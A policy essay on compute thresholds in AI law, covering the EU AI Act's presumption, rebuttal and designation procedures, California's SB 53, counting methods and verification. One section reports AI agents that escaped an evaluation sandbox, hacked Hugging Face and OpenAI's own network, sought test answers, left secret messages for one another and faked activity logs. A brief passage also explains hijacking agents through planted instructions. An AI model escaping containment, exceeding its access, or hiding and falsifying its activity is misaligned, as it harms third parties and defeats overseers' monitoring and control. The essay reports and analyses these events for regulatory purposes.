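Repeated attempts help most when success is easy to recognise. Suppose a model completes a task in 5 percent of its attempts, and each attempt is independent. The chance that at least one of 50 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92 percent. An attacker can easily tell which of 50 programs broke into a computer, but someone who wanted the best of 50 essays would have to compare them.

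*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Andy Jones, 2021) measured how much inference compute can replace training compute in programs that play the board game Hex. It found that ten times as much training compute could replace about 15 times as much compute during play. If that rate applied to language models, a developer could make a model trained with 10^25 FLOP perform like one trained with 10^26 by using about 15 times as much compute on each answer. There is no reason to expect such a consistent rate outside a board game. In language models, the gain from longer reasoning varies by task, and it hardly helps with some, such as recalling an obscure fact.

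In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argues that the effects of extra inference on regulation depend on where it takes place. If developers use it mainly when customers run the model, it could derail governance based on training thresholds, since a model's training total would no longer limit what it can do. Ord also argues that if the best performance requires expensive computation for every answer, fewer people can afford it, with the benefit that stolen or openly published weights matter less.

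If developers instead use inference during training, for example to produce better answers for the next version to learn from, Ord thinks the effects are harder to predict and could range from a revival of ordinary scaling to AI that repeatedly improves itself. An exact count handles this case better, because the European Commission's rules include the computation used to generate private training data, even though it is inference.

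Adding customers' computation to the training total wouldn't fix the problem. Suppose a model has 100 billion active parameters and uses a million tokens on each attempt at a task. Fifty attempts take 10^19 FLOP, a millionth of the EU threshold, so including them would barely change the total, even if they raised the chance of success from 5 percent to 92 percent. If customers together generated 10 trillion tokens a day with the same model, they would use 2 × 10^24 FLOP a day and reach 10^25 in five days. The combined total would then mostly reflect how much customers used the model.

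### Danger at low totals

Risk also depends on factors that neither training nor inference compute reflects. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that DeepSeek's latest models were below California's threshold, although tests by the U.S. Center for AI Standards and Innovation had found them far easier to hijack or manipulate than comparable American models. An attacker hijacks an AI agent by planting instructions in material the agent reads, such as an email. The models differed in their safeguards, which developers can add or neglect at almost any level of compute. An earlier version of SB 53 covered some models below the threshold, but lawmakers removed that coverage to meet opponents' concerns, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

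An exact count can also miss the risks of specialised models. President Biden's 2023 executive order set a threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. This was a thousandth of its general threshold, evidently because the drafters thought that a small model could be dangerous in that field. California, New York and Illinois kept only the general figure, and their definition of a foundation model would exclude many specialised models however much compute they used. Heim and Koessler accept that some models trained with little compute pose serious risks, and expect other laws to deal with part of the problem.

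### The Hugging Face incident

In the summer of 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI escaped an internal test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models and data. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, and had reduced their safeguards to do so. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes how the models got past the controls meant to isolate them and also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research network. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. They were apparently looking for the answers to the test there, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that OpenAI had not released.

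At a California legislative hearing on 10 August, a deputy director in the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53 (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The official might have meant the compute threshold or the seriousness of the incident, and the two readings have very different implications for reform.

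Under SB 53, a frontier developer must report any critical safety incident "pertaining to its frontier models" within 15 days, according to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The duty therefore applies only if the model exceeds 10^26 operations and the event meets the law's definition of a critical safety incident.

The break-in clearly falls outside most of the definition. Another law firm, O'Melveny, explains that theft of a model's weights, tampering with them, and loss of control over a model count only if they result in death or bodily injury. The definition also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, but nobody has reported deaths, injuries or damage on that scale from the Hugging Face incident.

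The remaining category is less clear. It covers a frontier model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour. Mission Local reports that the evaluation group METR found the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs. METR published its findings in late August, after the official had spoken at the hearing. The behaviour looks like deception aimed at the developer. KQED reads the law as excluding the type of evaluation OpenAI was running. But OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, and it's at least arguable that such a test isn't designed to elicit faked logs. Whether the behaviour showed a materially higher catastrophic risk is also a judgement call.

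A spokesperson for the state's emergency office told Mission Local that the law wasn't meant to require a report of every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. That explanation relies on the definition of an incident and doesn't mention the model's compute. McCandlish instead blames reliance on the compute threshold, according to 凤凰网. OpenAI hasn't published the training compute of the models involved, so outsiders can't tell whether they exceeded 10^26 operations.

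On the state's reading, the definition alone excluded the incident, and the compute threshold may have excluded it too. So neither a lower threshold nor a better accounting rule would have been enough to make OpenAI report it. OpenAI itself asked California in August to extend the law to serious incidents during training and evaluation (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*), and a state report in November recommended wider incident reporting (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*). Although OpenAI had no duty to report the incident, California's attorney general has since sued the company over its safeguards (Bonk, 2026, *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*).

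The incident also shows how much can depend on the way a developer runs a model. About 1,200 agents found the message board they used to coordinate, and 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, according to Mission Local. The models' training compute would have been the same if OpenAI had run a single agent with its normal safeguards on and no route to the internet.

### Large models that pose little risk

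Compute thresholds can also cover models that don't need regulatory attention. Sara Hooker, who then led the research arm of the AI company Cohere, gave examples of large but weak models in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). One was Falcon 180B, released in 2023 with 180 billion parameters. A year later, the much smaller Llama 3 8B outperformed it.

The problem appears in the models' training compute as well as their size. Falcon trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP by the standard formula. Llama 3 8B trained on 15 trillion tokens and took about 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a fifth as much. A threshold of 10^24 FLOP would have covered Falcon but missed Llama 3 8B, the stronger model.

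Age has a similar effect, because a model's compute total never falls as newer models overtake it. GPT-4 was one of the most capable models in early 2023. Many smaller models now outperform it, but its estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP still puts it above the EU threshold of 10^25. A general-purpose video generator could also exceed that threshold, because video data is so large, and yet be useless to someone planning a cyberattack. It could still cause harm in other ways, such as by producing convincing fakes, so whether it poses little risk depends on which risks the law is meant to address.

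Hooker concluded that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and that current thresholds are likely to fail. When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he raised a related concern, writing that focusing on the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", as KQED reports. A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same compute threshold but lighter duties.

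Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker overlooks what a threshold is for. They want it used only as a first filter to pick out models for closer examination. A company could drop a precaution if later tests showed it was unnecessary.

Heim and Koessler's argument is a good answer to concerns about weak models above the threshold. If a regulator examines 20 models and finds 15 of them harmless, the result is 15 sets of unnecessary tests and reports. The argument is a much weaker answer to concerns about strong models below the threshold. A later test can clear a model that the filter selected by mistake, but nobody has to run that test on a model the filter missed. The argument therefore works best with a fairly low threshold, or with another way to bring in models below it, such as the Commission's power of designation.

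Erben and colleagues more modestly recommend using compute to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models at any given time, instead of tracking a fixed level of capability. That removes much of the error caused by improvements in algorithms, because models of the same age tend to benefit from similar methods. But it doesn't correct for differences between companies. If Anthropic does reach the frontier with less compute than its competitors, a ranking by compute would place its models too low and would be most likely to miss the most efficient developer.

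## How can regulators decide cases near the threshold?

Even under good accounting principles, some developers will report compute totals close to a threshold, and some models will be much stronger or weaker than their totals would lead one to expect. A regulator can write detailed rules for such cases in advance, or state a general aim and judge each case as it comes up. Europe's procedures mix the two, and it matters a good deal who has to prove what.

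### Rules and standards

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes rules from standards by when someone decides what the law requires. With a rule, such as a speed limit of 90 kilometres an hour, lawmakers decide in advance what people may do. With a standard, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, a court or regulator decides afterwards whether the driver went too fast. Rules usually take more work to write, because somebody has to work out the answer for everyone. Standards take more work to use, because each person needs advice before acting and each official has to work out the answer again.

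A detailed rule therefore saves money when the same question comes up often. Suppose a rule on one training technique costs €500,000 to research and write, and €10,000 per case to apply. A general standard costs €50,000 to write and €100,000 per case to apply. After five cases, each approach has cost €550,000. After twenty, the rule has cost €700,000 and the standard €2.05 million. Nearly every frontier developer generates synthetic data, so a detailed rule on it is worth writing, unlike a rule on a technique that two companies try and then drop.

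Kaplow also argued that people follow the law more closely when they can easily find out, before they act, what it requires. This matters for compute because a developer can't undo operations it has already run. But a rule that is easy to apply can still cover the wrong cases. A fixed FLOP threshold, for example, can include weak models and miss strong ones.

John Braithwaite, an Australian scholar of regulation, used tax law to argue that precise rules give certainty only in simple, stable fields. In a complex field that keeps changing, each precise rule gives advisers a boundary to work around. The legislature responds with another rule, and eventually nobody is sure how the rules fit together.

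In *Making tax law more certain*, Braithwaite proposes making general principles binding, including one against avoidance. Lawmakers would also write specific rules for perhaps a dozen common arrangements, as worked examples of the principles. If a rule and a principle conflicted, the principle would override the rule. Braithwaite expects some judges to keep putting the rules first out of habit, and discusses how to respond.

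The European Commission's annex on training compute also gives a general principle followed by examples, but it doesn't state which prevails when they conflict. The developer described earlier could therefore use the exclusion for teacher models to leave its reinforcement learning out of the total. Under Braithwaite's approach, the reinforcement learning would count because it plainly contributed to the final model's capabilities. But with that approach, another developer might rely on the published exclusion in good faith and learn only afterwards that it gave no protection.

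Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, applied this debate to frontier AI. They recommend starting with high-level principles for safe development, having regulators and outside experts closely monitor how companies follow them, and moving towards rules over time. Their advice assumes that the risks are poorly understood and changing, that safety practices are immature, that regulators lack expertise, and that large developers can cope with legal uncertainty. Where these assumptions don't hold, they accept that more rules may be better.

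They were writing mainly about safety measures, and counting compute is a better candidate for early rules. A regulator can decide whether discarded data counts without knowing how to make a model safe. Developers near the EU threshold may also be smaller than the leading laboratories, and less able to cope with uncertainty. The assumption about expertise still applies, though, because companies keep many training methods secret and a regulator can't write a good rule for a method it has never heard of.

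### An accounting line that failed

American financial regulators have already had to replace a numerical threshold that companies had learned to exploit. In the 1990s, a company could set up a legal entity to hold assets and borrow money, and leave the entity's debts out of its own accounts. Accountants generally allowed this if an outside investor contributed equity worth at least 3 percent of the entity's assets. The figure began as a minimum in guidance on leasing deals, but companies and their auditors came to treat it as sufficient. A company could keep $100 million of assets and the debt that financed them off its books if an outsider invested $3 million, even if the company bore nearly all the risk.

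The energy company Enron used many such entities. One of them, Chewco, failed even the 3 percent test, because cash from a partnership linked to Enron backed more than half of the supposedly independent equity. In November 2001, Enron corrected its accounts to include Chewco and that partnership, which added more than $500 million to its reported debt for each year from 1997 to 2000. Enron went bankrupt the following month.

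In 2003 the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which writes American accounting standards, replaced the numerical threshold with a principle. If an entity lacked enough equity to finance its own activities, the company that bore most of its expected losses had to include the entity in its own accounts. The standard also presumed that equity below 10 percent of assets was too little unless the company could show otherwise, but equity above 10 percent was not automatically enough.

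That combination resembles the EU's procedure for AI models, in which a number determines who has to make the case but not the outcome. It also gives some support to Cunningham (2007), who argues in *A Prescription to Retire the Rhetoric of "Principles-Based Systems" in Corporate Law* that complex systems such as accounting can't fairly be called either "rules-based" or "principles-based". The accounting standard had one advantage that AI regulators lack, because auditors already inspected the companies' books every year.

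### Presumption and rebuttal

*Article 52* of the AI Act, in the European Commission's online edition, sets out the procedure for models that the EU presumes to have high-impact capabilities. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model passing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider may attach arguments against the classification, which the Commission then accepts or rejects.

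The provider bears the burden of proof, and under the Commission's guidelines its arguments must be substantial enough to call the presumption "manifestly" into question. Useful evidence includes benchmark results (or forecasts, if training isn't finished) and details of the model's architecture and data. The Commission compares the model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification and considers how far its compute exceeds the threshold. A provider whose model was trained with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP therefore has a much better chance of succeeding than one whose model has the same mediocre benchmark scores but was trained with 8 × 10^25.

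The European Commission would still treat a model as posing systemic risk even if the provider showed that its filters block nearly every dangerous request. It would consider the filters later, when judging whether the provider had reduced that risk. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider can argue either that its model lacks the most advanced capabilities or that it poses no systemic risk for other reasons. Since safeguards are excluded, it isn't obvious what those other reasons would be.

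Filing arguments doesn't suspend the provider's duties. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the duties apply from the moment the model met the condition. If it accepts them, the duties end only when it informs the provider. Before a rejection, the provider can read a draft of the decision, see the file and respond. After an acceptance, the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, and the Commission can still designate the model.

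Rebuttal can exempt weak models that the compute threshold catches by mistake, and it can also make some counting disputes unnecessary. Suppose a provider's total is 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP without certain synthetic data and 1.02 × 10^25 with it. If the model is clearly less capable than the most advanced models, the provider can accept the higher figure and argue that the model's capabilities don't justify the stricter rules. That is probably easier than persuading a court that the data shouldn't count.

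### Designating models below the threshold

The Commission can also classify a model that never reaches 10^25 FLOP, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises it. Under Article 51(1)(b), the model must have capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models. Annex XIII lists the criteria: number of parameters, quality or size of the data set, training compute, kinds of input and output, benchmark results and level of autonomy, reach in the European market, and number of registered users. Under the annex, a model is presumed to have a high market impact once it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

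To designate a model, the Commission has to show that it qualifies, and the provider's duties start only when the provider learns of the decision. Designation can cover strong models whose training compute understates their capability, such as a hypothetical successor to DeepSeek-V3 that matched the frontier with 6 × 10^24 FLOP. The Commission has to find these models first. Benchmarks and user numbers are often public, but a company may keep a capable model for internal use for months.

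Six months after a designation, the provider can ask for a reassessment if it has objective, detailed and new reasons. If the request is refused, it can ask again six months later. A model that was near the frontier in January might reasonably lose its designation the following year because newer models have overtaken it. But Article 52 gives the right to request reassessment only to providers of designated models, so it isn't clear how a provider whose model exceeded the threshold could get the classification lifted for the same reason.

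The Commission can also designate a model when its provider should have sent a notification and didn't. In that case the duties apply from the moment the model met the condition, and the provider risks a fine.

Article 52 requires the Commission to publish an up-to-date list of models with systemic risk, subject to the protection of trade secrets. Companies that modify other people's models need this list because the fallback for the one-third rule depends on whether the original model has systemic risk.

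### When a developer has to notify

The two-week deadline can start well before a developer passes the threshold. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the Commission's draft and final guidelines, notes that the final version explicitly allows for a duty to notify before training is complete. Under the guidelines, providers should estimate their total compute before the large pre-training run starts.

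Erben and colleagues broke down what a developer typically knows at each stage.

| Stage | Typical timing | What the developer knows |
|---|---|---|
| Planning infrastructure | 3 to 12 months before training | Rough size of the model, maximum available compute |
| Designing the architecture | 1 to 3 months before | Preliminary parameter count and amount of data |
| Scaling experiments | 2 to 6 weeks before | Tested design, more reliable compute estimate |
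| Committing resources | Days to 2 weeks before | Final configuration and reserved chips |
| Start of training | Day 0 | First measurements of actual use |
| End of training | 2 to 6 months after the start | Final total for the run |

The study recommends notification when the developer commits its resources, since by then the estimate is good and most of the compute is still unused. It is inconsistent about when this happens, however. The table puts this stage at most two weeks before training, while the summary suggests three to four weeks in one place and one to three in another. With a two-week deadline, a developer that knew four weeks ahead would have to notify at least two weeks before training started, while one that knew a week ahead could wait until a week after the start. Either date would leave the Commission at least seven weeks before the end of a two-month run, which should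 be enough to prepare an evaluation.

The developer has to supply the evidence. Erben and colleagues suggest that it first report the number and type of chips, their expected utilisation, the estimation method, the shortest and longest planned run, and an expected completion date. They would require a fuller submission when training ends and another when the model is final. Reporting in stages helps when a fact is missing only because the run hasn't happened yet.

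Early notification makes the right to rebut harder to use, because the provider has to present its arguments with the notification, when there may be no model to test. It can offer forecasts based on smaller models, or comparisons with similar existing ones. Erben and colleagues mention a proposal that would make such forecasts more useful. The developer would predict its test results from early evaluations, and the regulator would later check the predictions. If they were badly wrong, that would show the developer didn't understand how its model was developing, and the regulator could impose further requirements.

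### Itemised reports and a reporting band

Casper and colleagues' itemised report would let a regulator recalculate the total under each plausible reading of the rules. If every reading puts the model on the same side of the threshold, nobody has to settle which one is right. If the result depends on a single line, such as 8 × 10^23 FLOP for discarded data, the regulator can ask the developer to justify only that line.

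The report also separates missing facts from judgement calls. An entry such as "supplier's compute unknown, estimated from 40 billion tokens" requires evidence from the supplier, while "safety training, excluded because it did not raise capability scores" requires a decision about what counts as a capability. The Commission's notification currently requires only the total, to two significant figures, and a description of how the provider estimated it.

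A regulator could also ask developers slightly below the threshold for itemised reports, without imposing the other duties. In Europe the band could run from 7.7 × 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP, where the true total could exceed the threshold under the Commission's 30 percent margin. With the same margin, the American band would start at 7.7 × 10^25 operations. The lower edge would still be arbitrary, but a developer that crossed it would only have to submit the report.

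Most providers in the European band must record their training compute and give the record to the Commission on request. Providers of open-source models without systemic risk are exempt. Apertus, for example, was probably trained with around 8 × 10^24 FLOP, which puts it in the band, and would benefit from the exemption, although its developers have published their figures anyway. The Commission could ask exempt providers for information under its general powers, but a standing reporting rule would be more predictable. The reports would also help the Commission find candidates for designation.

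### Advance rulings

Tax authorities have a procedure for telling people the legal result of a transaction before they commit money. In the United States, a taxpayer can describe a planned transaction to the Internal Revenue Service and ask for a private letter ruling. The ruling binds the agency for that taxpayer if the transaction takes place as described, but other taxpayers can't rely on it.

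A compute regulator could do the same. Before starting, the developer that generates ten batches of practice problems and rejects nine would explain how it plans to change the program between batches and ask whether the ten count as one effort. The regulator would answer by a fixed date, and the answer would hold as long as the developer kept to its description. The developer would be responsible for describing the work fully and accurately.

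Advance rulings are useful when a rule is missing or a case calls for judgement, because the regulator gives an answer before the developer uses the compute. They can't supply missing facts, because the regulator has to trust the developer's description. Article 52 of the EU AI Act doesn't provide for advance rulings. The Commission's guidelines encourage providers that foresee difficulties to contact the AI Office, but informal advice wouldn't necessarily bind the Commission.

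If the regulator published its rulings without company names, other developers could use them too. In Kaplow's terms, each published ruling adds some content to the standard in advance, so the regulator gradually builds up rules for questions developers have actually asked. However, the companies with the best lawyers may ask most of the questions and frame them to suit their own methods.

### Checking the figures

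All these procedures start from numbers the developer supplies. Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than tenfold between a developer's two estimates as evidence that it hasn't complied. Some tolerance is necessary, but tenfold is far too generous near a threshold. A developer that had used 4 × 10^25 FLOP could report 8 × 10^24 by one method and the true figure by the other, and the fivefold gap would be within the limit. A dishonest developer could also adjust both figures to match.

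Electricity use provides a partly independent check on reported compute. At 40 percent utilisation, performing 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million chip-hours on H100s. If each chip draws one kilowatt, including its share of cooling and networking, the run uses about 7 gigawatt-hours. If a developer reported 8 × 10^24 FLOP but used 14 gigawatt-hours for training, a regulator would have reason to ask why. There might be an innocent explanation, such as poor utilisation or many discarded experiments. The AI Act already requires most providers to document a model's known or estimated energy consumption.

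When a developer rents its chips, the regulator could compare its report with the cloud company's billing records. A developer that rents tens of thousands of chips on a fast shared network for two months is probably doing a large training run, and the records give a rough upper limit on the compute it could have used. A developer could avoid detection by splitting the work between several cloud companies. Erben and colleagues also note that around 75 percent of data centres are outside Europe, so the Commission would need help from other governments. As a simpler alternative, they suggest that developers could voluntarily ask their cloud company for the records and submit them as proof.

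Finding an undeclared run is harder. Cloud companies could identify their largest customers, as banks do to prevent money laundering. Regulators could also keep a register of large clusters. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, required companies to report clusters with a theoretical speed above 10^20 operations a second. That limit would have been too high for the EU, because a cluster a tenth as fast, running at 40 percent utilisation, reaches the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in 29 days.

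Erben and colleagues would also look for models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. Regulators should treat such a result as a reason to ask questions, not as proof of fraud, because an efficient developer or one that used a strong teacher model would produce the same pattern. If Anthropic trains as efficiently as it believes, honest reports on its models could look suspicious.

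Employees may know what the records leave out, such as a large synthetic data project that the company logged under a different product. The AI Act applies the EU's existing whistleblower directive, which protects people from retaliation when they report breaches. The regulator can use a tip to decide where to look, but will usually still need logs to establish the amount of compute.

### Workload logs

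Better logs would make most of these checks easier. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, November 2026) proposed a detailed logging system for a different purpose, to let AI companies show that they have moved computing power from making AI more capable to other uses, such as serving customers.

Each company would keep a database of all its workloads, measured in chip-hours. Every entry would record who ran the job, when, and on what type of chip. For research jobs, the entry would also identify the code and data sets, and link to any jobs or AI agents that the job started. For inference, it would record the model, the number of tokens and whether the output is used for training.

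The company would then convert compute from different chips into a common unit and use AI systems and human reviewers to classify the work. Work that improves capabilities counts as capabilities work, even if it also improves safety. In Dean and Larsen's example disclosure, 64 percent of compute goes to capabilities research and development, 19 percent to serving customers, 4 percent to safeguards and 4 percent to other research, while 7 percent is idle. The remaining 2 percent both serves customers and produces training data.

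A company would publish such a breakdown perhaps every two weeks, with an estimated error rate, and an outside auditor would verify it. The company would also describe a random sample of, say, 30 projects that it had classified as unrelated to capabilities, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. If 10 percent of the compute in that category belonged under capabilities, the sample would include at least one misclassified project about 96 percent of the time. At 2 percent, the chance would fall to about 45 percent. These figures assume that a reader can recognise a misclassified project from its description, but the company could write vague descriptions.

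The logs would need two changes before a regulator could use them for thresholds. Dean and Larsen measure a company's whole computing budget, while the legal thresholds apply to the number of operations used for each model. Their log entries for research jobs don't name a model, so the company would have to add a field listing the models each job contributed to. It would also have to record utilisation, because chip-hours alone aren't enough to calculate the number of operations.

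With those additions, the field showing whether output feeds into training would be especially useful. It would identify private synthetic data and answers generated during reinforcement learning, which developers could otherwise leave out by classing them as ordinary inference. The classification rule would also settle some disputes about mixed purposes. For example, refusal training that makes a model better at following instructions would count, whatever the engineers intended. Dean and Larsen acknowledge that they have no crisp definition of capabilities work and that there are many edge cases, so the judgement calls described earlier would remain.

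### Cost, secrecy and discretion

Keeping these records would cost developers money, but little compared with the training itself. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, reports that many large companies already log compute by project, and that the main cloud services give customers tools for tracking it. Companies need the information to manage their budgets. A shared standard would still add some expense, since practices can differ even between divisions of one company. Heim and Koessler put the price of 10^25 FLOP at $7 million, so a report that cost $70,000 to prepare would add 1 percent. Reporting bands and simple estimates for models far below the threshold would spare most developers this expense.

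The objection about secrecy is stronger. Anyone who learned that a model took 9 × 10^24 FLOP and 15 trillion training tokens could work out that it has about 100 billion active parameters. An itemised report would reveal even more, including how much compute the company uses for reinforcement learning. Regulators can limit the damage by keeping the details confidential and publishing only the classification. The European Commission already makes providers send notifications through EU SEND, a platform designed to protect confidential documents. Alternatively, an outside auditor could examine the logs on the company's premises and report only the total. That protects the company better, but it gives the regulator less chance to question how the auditor classified the work.

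Some companies will worry about the regulator's discretion. Two providers with the same total could get different results if one writes a better rebuttal, and officials might treat a company leniently because their government favours it. Orrick notes that the European Commission expects providers that haven't signed its code of practice to report how they comply, but hasn't specified the legal basis for this. However, the Commission must give reasons when it rejects a rebuttal, and the Court of Justice has the final say on what the Act means. Published rulings would also let companies compare their treatment.

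Difficult cases would remain even if regulators had no discretion. California's definition has no provision for rebuttal or designation, so a developer decides for itself whether its model passed 10^26 operations, and a court may later have to decide whether it was right. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), Singer, Bateman and colleagues explain that the law is meant to have companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check their claims. They conclude that California still needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation. Without that capacity, a developer's own reading of the threshold is likely to stand.

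### One model at 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP

Suppose a European company plans a new model and prepares this estimate before pre-training begins.

| Activity | Compute (FLOP) | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 7.5 × 10^24 | Counted |
| Reinforcement learning: updating parameters | 4 × 10^23 | Counted |
| Reinforcement learning: generating answers | 10^24 | Counted under the general principle |
| Private synthetic text | 6 × 10^23 | Counted |
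| **Estimated total** | **9.5 × 10^24** | |
| Rejected batches of synthetic text | 7 × 10^23 | Left out as failed experiments |

The estimate is below 10^25 FLOP, so the company doesn't have to notify the Commission on that basis alone. It must still monitor its compute and notify if it can reasonably foresee that the model is "reasonably likely" to pass the threshold. An overrun of just over 5 percent would take the model past it. If the company's past estimates have typically been off by about 10 percent in either direction, the chance of this is roughly 30 percent. The guidelines don't attach a probability to "reasonably likely", so careful lawyers could disagree about whether the company should notify now.

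The company starts training without notifying. On 1 March, it approves 8 percent more pre-training, which raises the total to 1.01 × 10^25. It now knows that the model will pass the threshold and must notify the Commission by 15 March, even if the run won't reach 10^25 until April. The notification requires rounding to two significant figures, which gives 1.0 × 10^25, equal to the threshold. The company must still notify, because the Act's test is whether the actual amount is greater than the threshold.

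With the notification, the company submits forecasts showing that the model will perform about as well as leading models did two years earlier. The company has a good case because of these forecasts and because the model is only slightly over the threshold. It must still meet the extra duties while it waits for the Commission's decision. If the Commission accepts its arguments in June, the duties end when the company hears the decision.

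If the company finishes at 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP without extending the run, and the model matches the most advanced models, the Commission can still designate it under Annex XIII. The duties begin when the company learns of the decision, and it can ask for a reassessment six months later.

The outcome would be worse if the Commission decided that the rejected batches were part of one successful data project. The total would then be 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP, and the company should have notified months ago. The duties would apply from the date the model met the condition, and the company could face a fine. Its original estimate was 7 percent too low, well within the 30 percent margin, but that margin applies to the accuracy of estimates and doesn't raise the threshold. The annex doesn't settle whether an honest estimate within the margin protects a provider from a fine. The company's easiest precaution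 would have been to list the rejected batches in an itemised report and ask the AI Office about them before training began.

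## Who should move the threshold, and on what evidence?

A threshold set at a fixed number of operations covers different models each year, because developers train larger models and get more capability from each operation. Somebody therefore has to revise it periodically. Whether it should go up or down depends on its purpose, which legislators haven't always made clear.

### Up or down

If legislators want to cover every model above a certain level of capability, the threshold has to fall as algorithms improve. If they want officials to examine only the leading few models, it has to rise, because more developers pass any fixed threshold each year.

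The thresholds these aims imply have diverged widely since President Biden's order introduced the 10^26 threshold in October 2023. That threshold was then about five times GPT-4's estimated total, and no model had reached it. The table shows where the threshold would be in December 2026 under each of three aims. The capability figure uses the eight-month halving time that Ho and colleagues estimated. The other two assume that the largest models take about 10^27 FLOP, as reported in EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*.

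| Aim | Direction | Threshold in December 2026 (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Cover the capability that took 10^26 FLOP in October 2023 | Down | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| Cover models within a factor of ten of the largest | Depends on the largest run | 10^26 |
| Cover only models five times larger than the largest today | Up | 5 × 10^27 |

All three figures are rough, but the highest is more than a thousand times the lowest, so better measurements wouldn't bring them together.

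Erben and colleagues mention two other reasons to raise a threshold. Society may adapt to a capability, for example when defenders use AI to fix software flaws before attackers can exploit them. Regulators also have limited staff. If a thorough evaluation takes five people three months, evaluating 20 models a year takes 25 people, and evaluating 200 takes 250.

European law leans towards covering the leading models. Article 3(64) of the AI Act defines high-impact capabilities relative to the most advanced models, so a model can lose its high-impact status without changing. But Article 51(3), which requires the Commission to update the threshold, mentions both algorithmic improvements and hardware efficiency. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, while more efficient hardware is a reason to raise it, because it makes large runs cheaper.

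California's position is similar. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, part of SB 53, calls for a definition that covers models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". But an attack that kills more than 50 people is just as serious if the attacker used an older model. In a finding in the act's text, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the legislature acknowledges that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may later pose catastrophic risks, and that this may require additional legislation.

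### How many models each threshold covers

By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above 10^25 FLOP, from 12 developers. The Center for Data Innovation identifies xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, as the first model above 10^26. It also cites Epoch's projection of roughly 30 notable models above 10^26 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, which means the number would double about every 13 months. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning projected 103 to 306 models above 10^25 and 45 to 148 above 10^26 by the end of 2028.

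These projections date from 2025 and assume that developers keep using more compute for each model. McCandlish disclosed that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP. This suggests that the number of models above that threshold could grow more slowly than projected, even if the number of very capable models doesn't.

Erben and colleagues recommended in 2025 that the EU raise its threshold to 10^26. They argued that 10^25 would cover too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. They proposed reviewing the threshold twice a year, considering how many models it covers, how much recent models have improved, and how much more efficient algorithms have become.

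Raising the threshold is a crude way to remove older models from the list. It would exempt GPT-4, at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, but also a far stronger 2026 model trained with 6 × 10^25 FLOP. The Commission would then have to find and designate the newer model individually. Letting a model's classification lapse once it has fallen well behind the frontier would shorten the list without exempting strong new models.

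The 10^26 threshold also fits the study's aim only briefly. If Epoch's projection is right, about 30 models will exceed it by 2027, more than the 10 to 20 that Erben and colleagues want regulators to examine. They acknowledge that their advice would probably have been different a year earlier, which supports their call for frequent reviews more than it supports any particular number.

### Who can change the number

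In the EU, the Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, a binding measure under powers granted by the AI Act. It must first consult experts from the member states. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then have three months to object, and either can extend that period by another three. If every twice-yearly review led to an amendment and either body extended the period each time, each amendment would take effect only around the time of the next review.

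California's Department of Technology can only make recommendations. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, it must report to the legislature on whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It must consider whether developers can tell before training or deployment that the law will apply to them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. It must also align its recommendations with any federal definition, as far as that is consistent with the purposes of California's law.

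These criteria favour keeping compute in the definition, since it meets all three fairly well. A capability test would do worse on the first two, even if it identified dangerous models more reliably. The Department could still recommend a capability test, because the law requires it to consider the criteria but does not set their weights.

California's legislators considered giving officials more power to change the threshold. An earlier version of SB 53 let the Attorney General update the definition of a large developer by regulation, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Legislators later removed that power in response to opponents' concerns, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. The *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act* (SB 1047), vetoed in 2024, would have let a state agency set the compute threshold from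 2027. If the agency hadn't acted by then, the original numbers would have stayed in force until it did.

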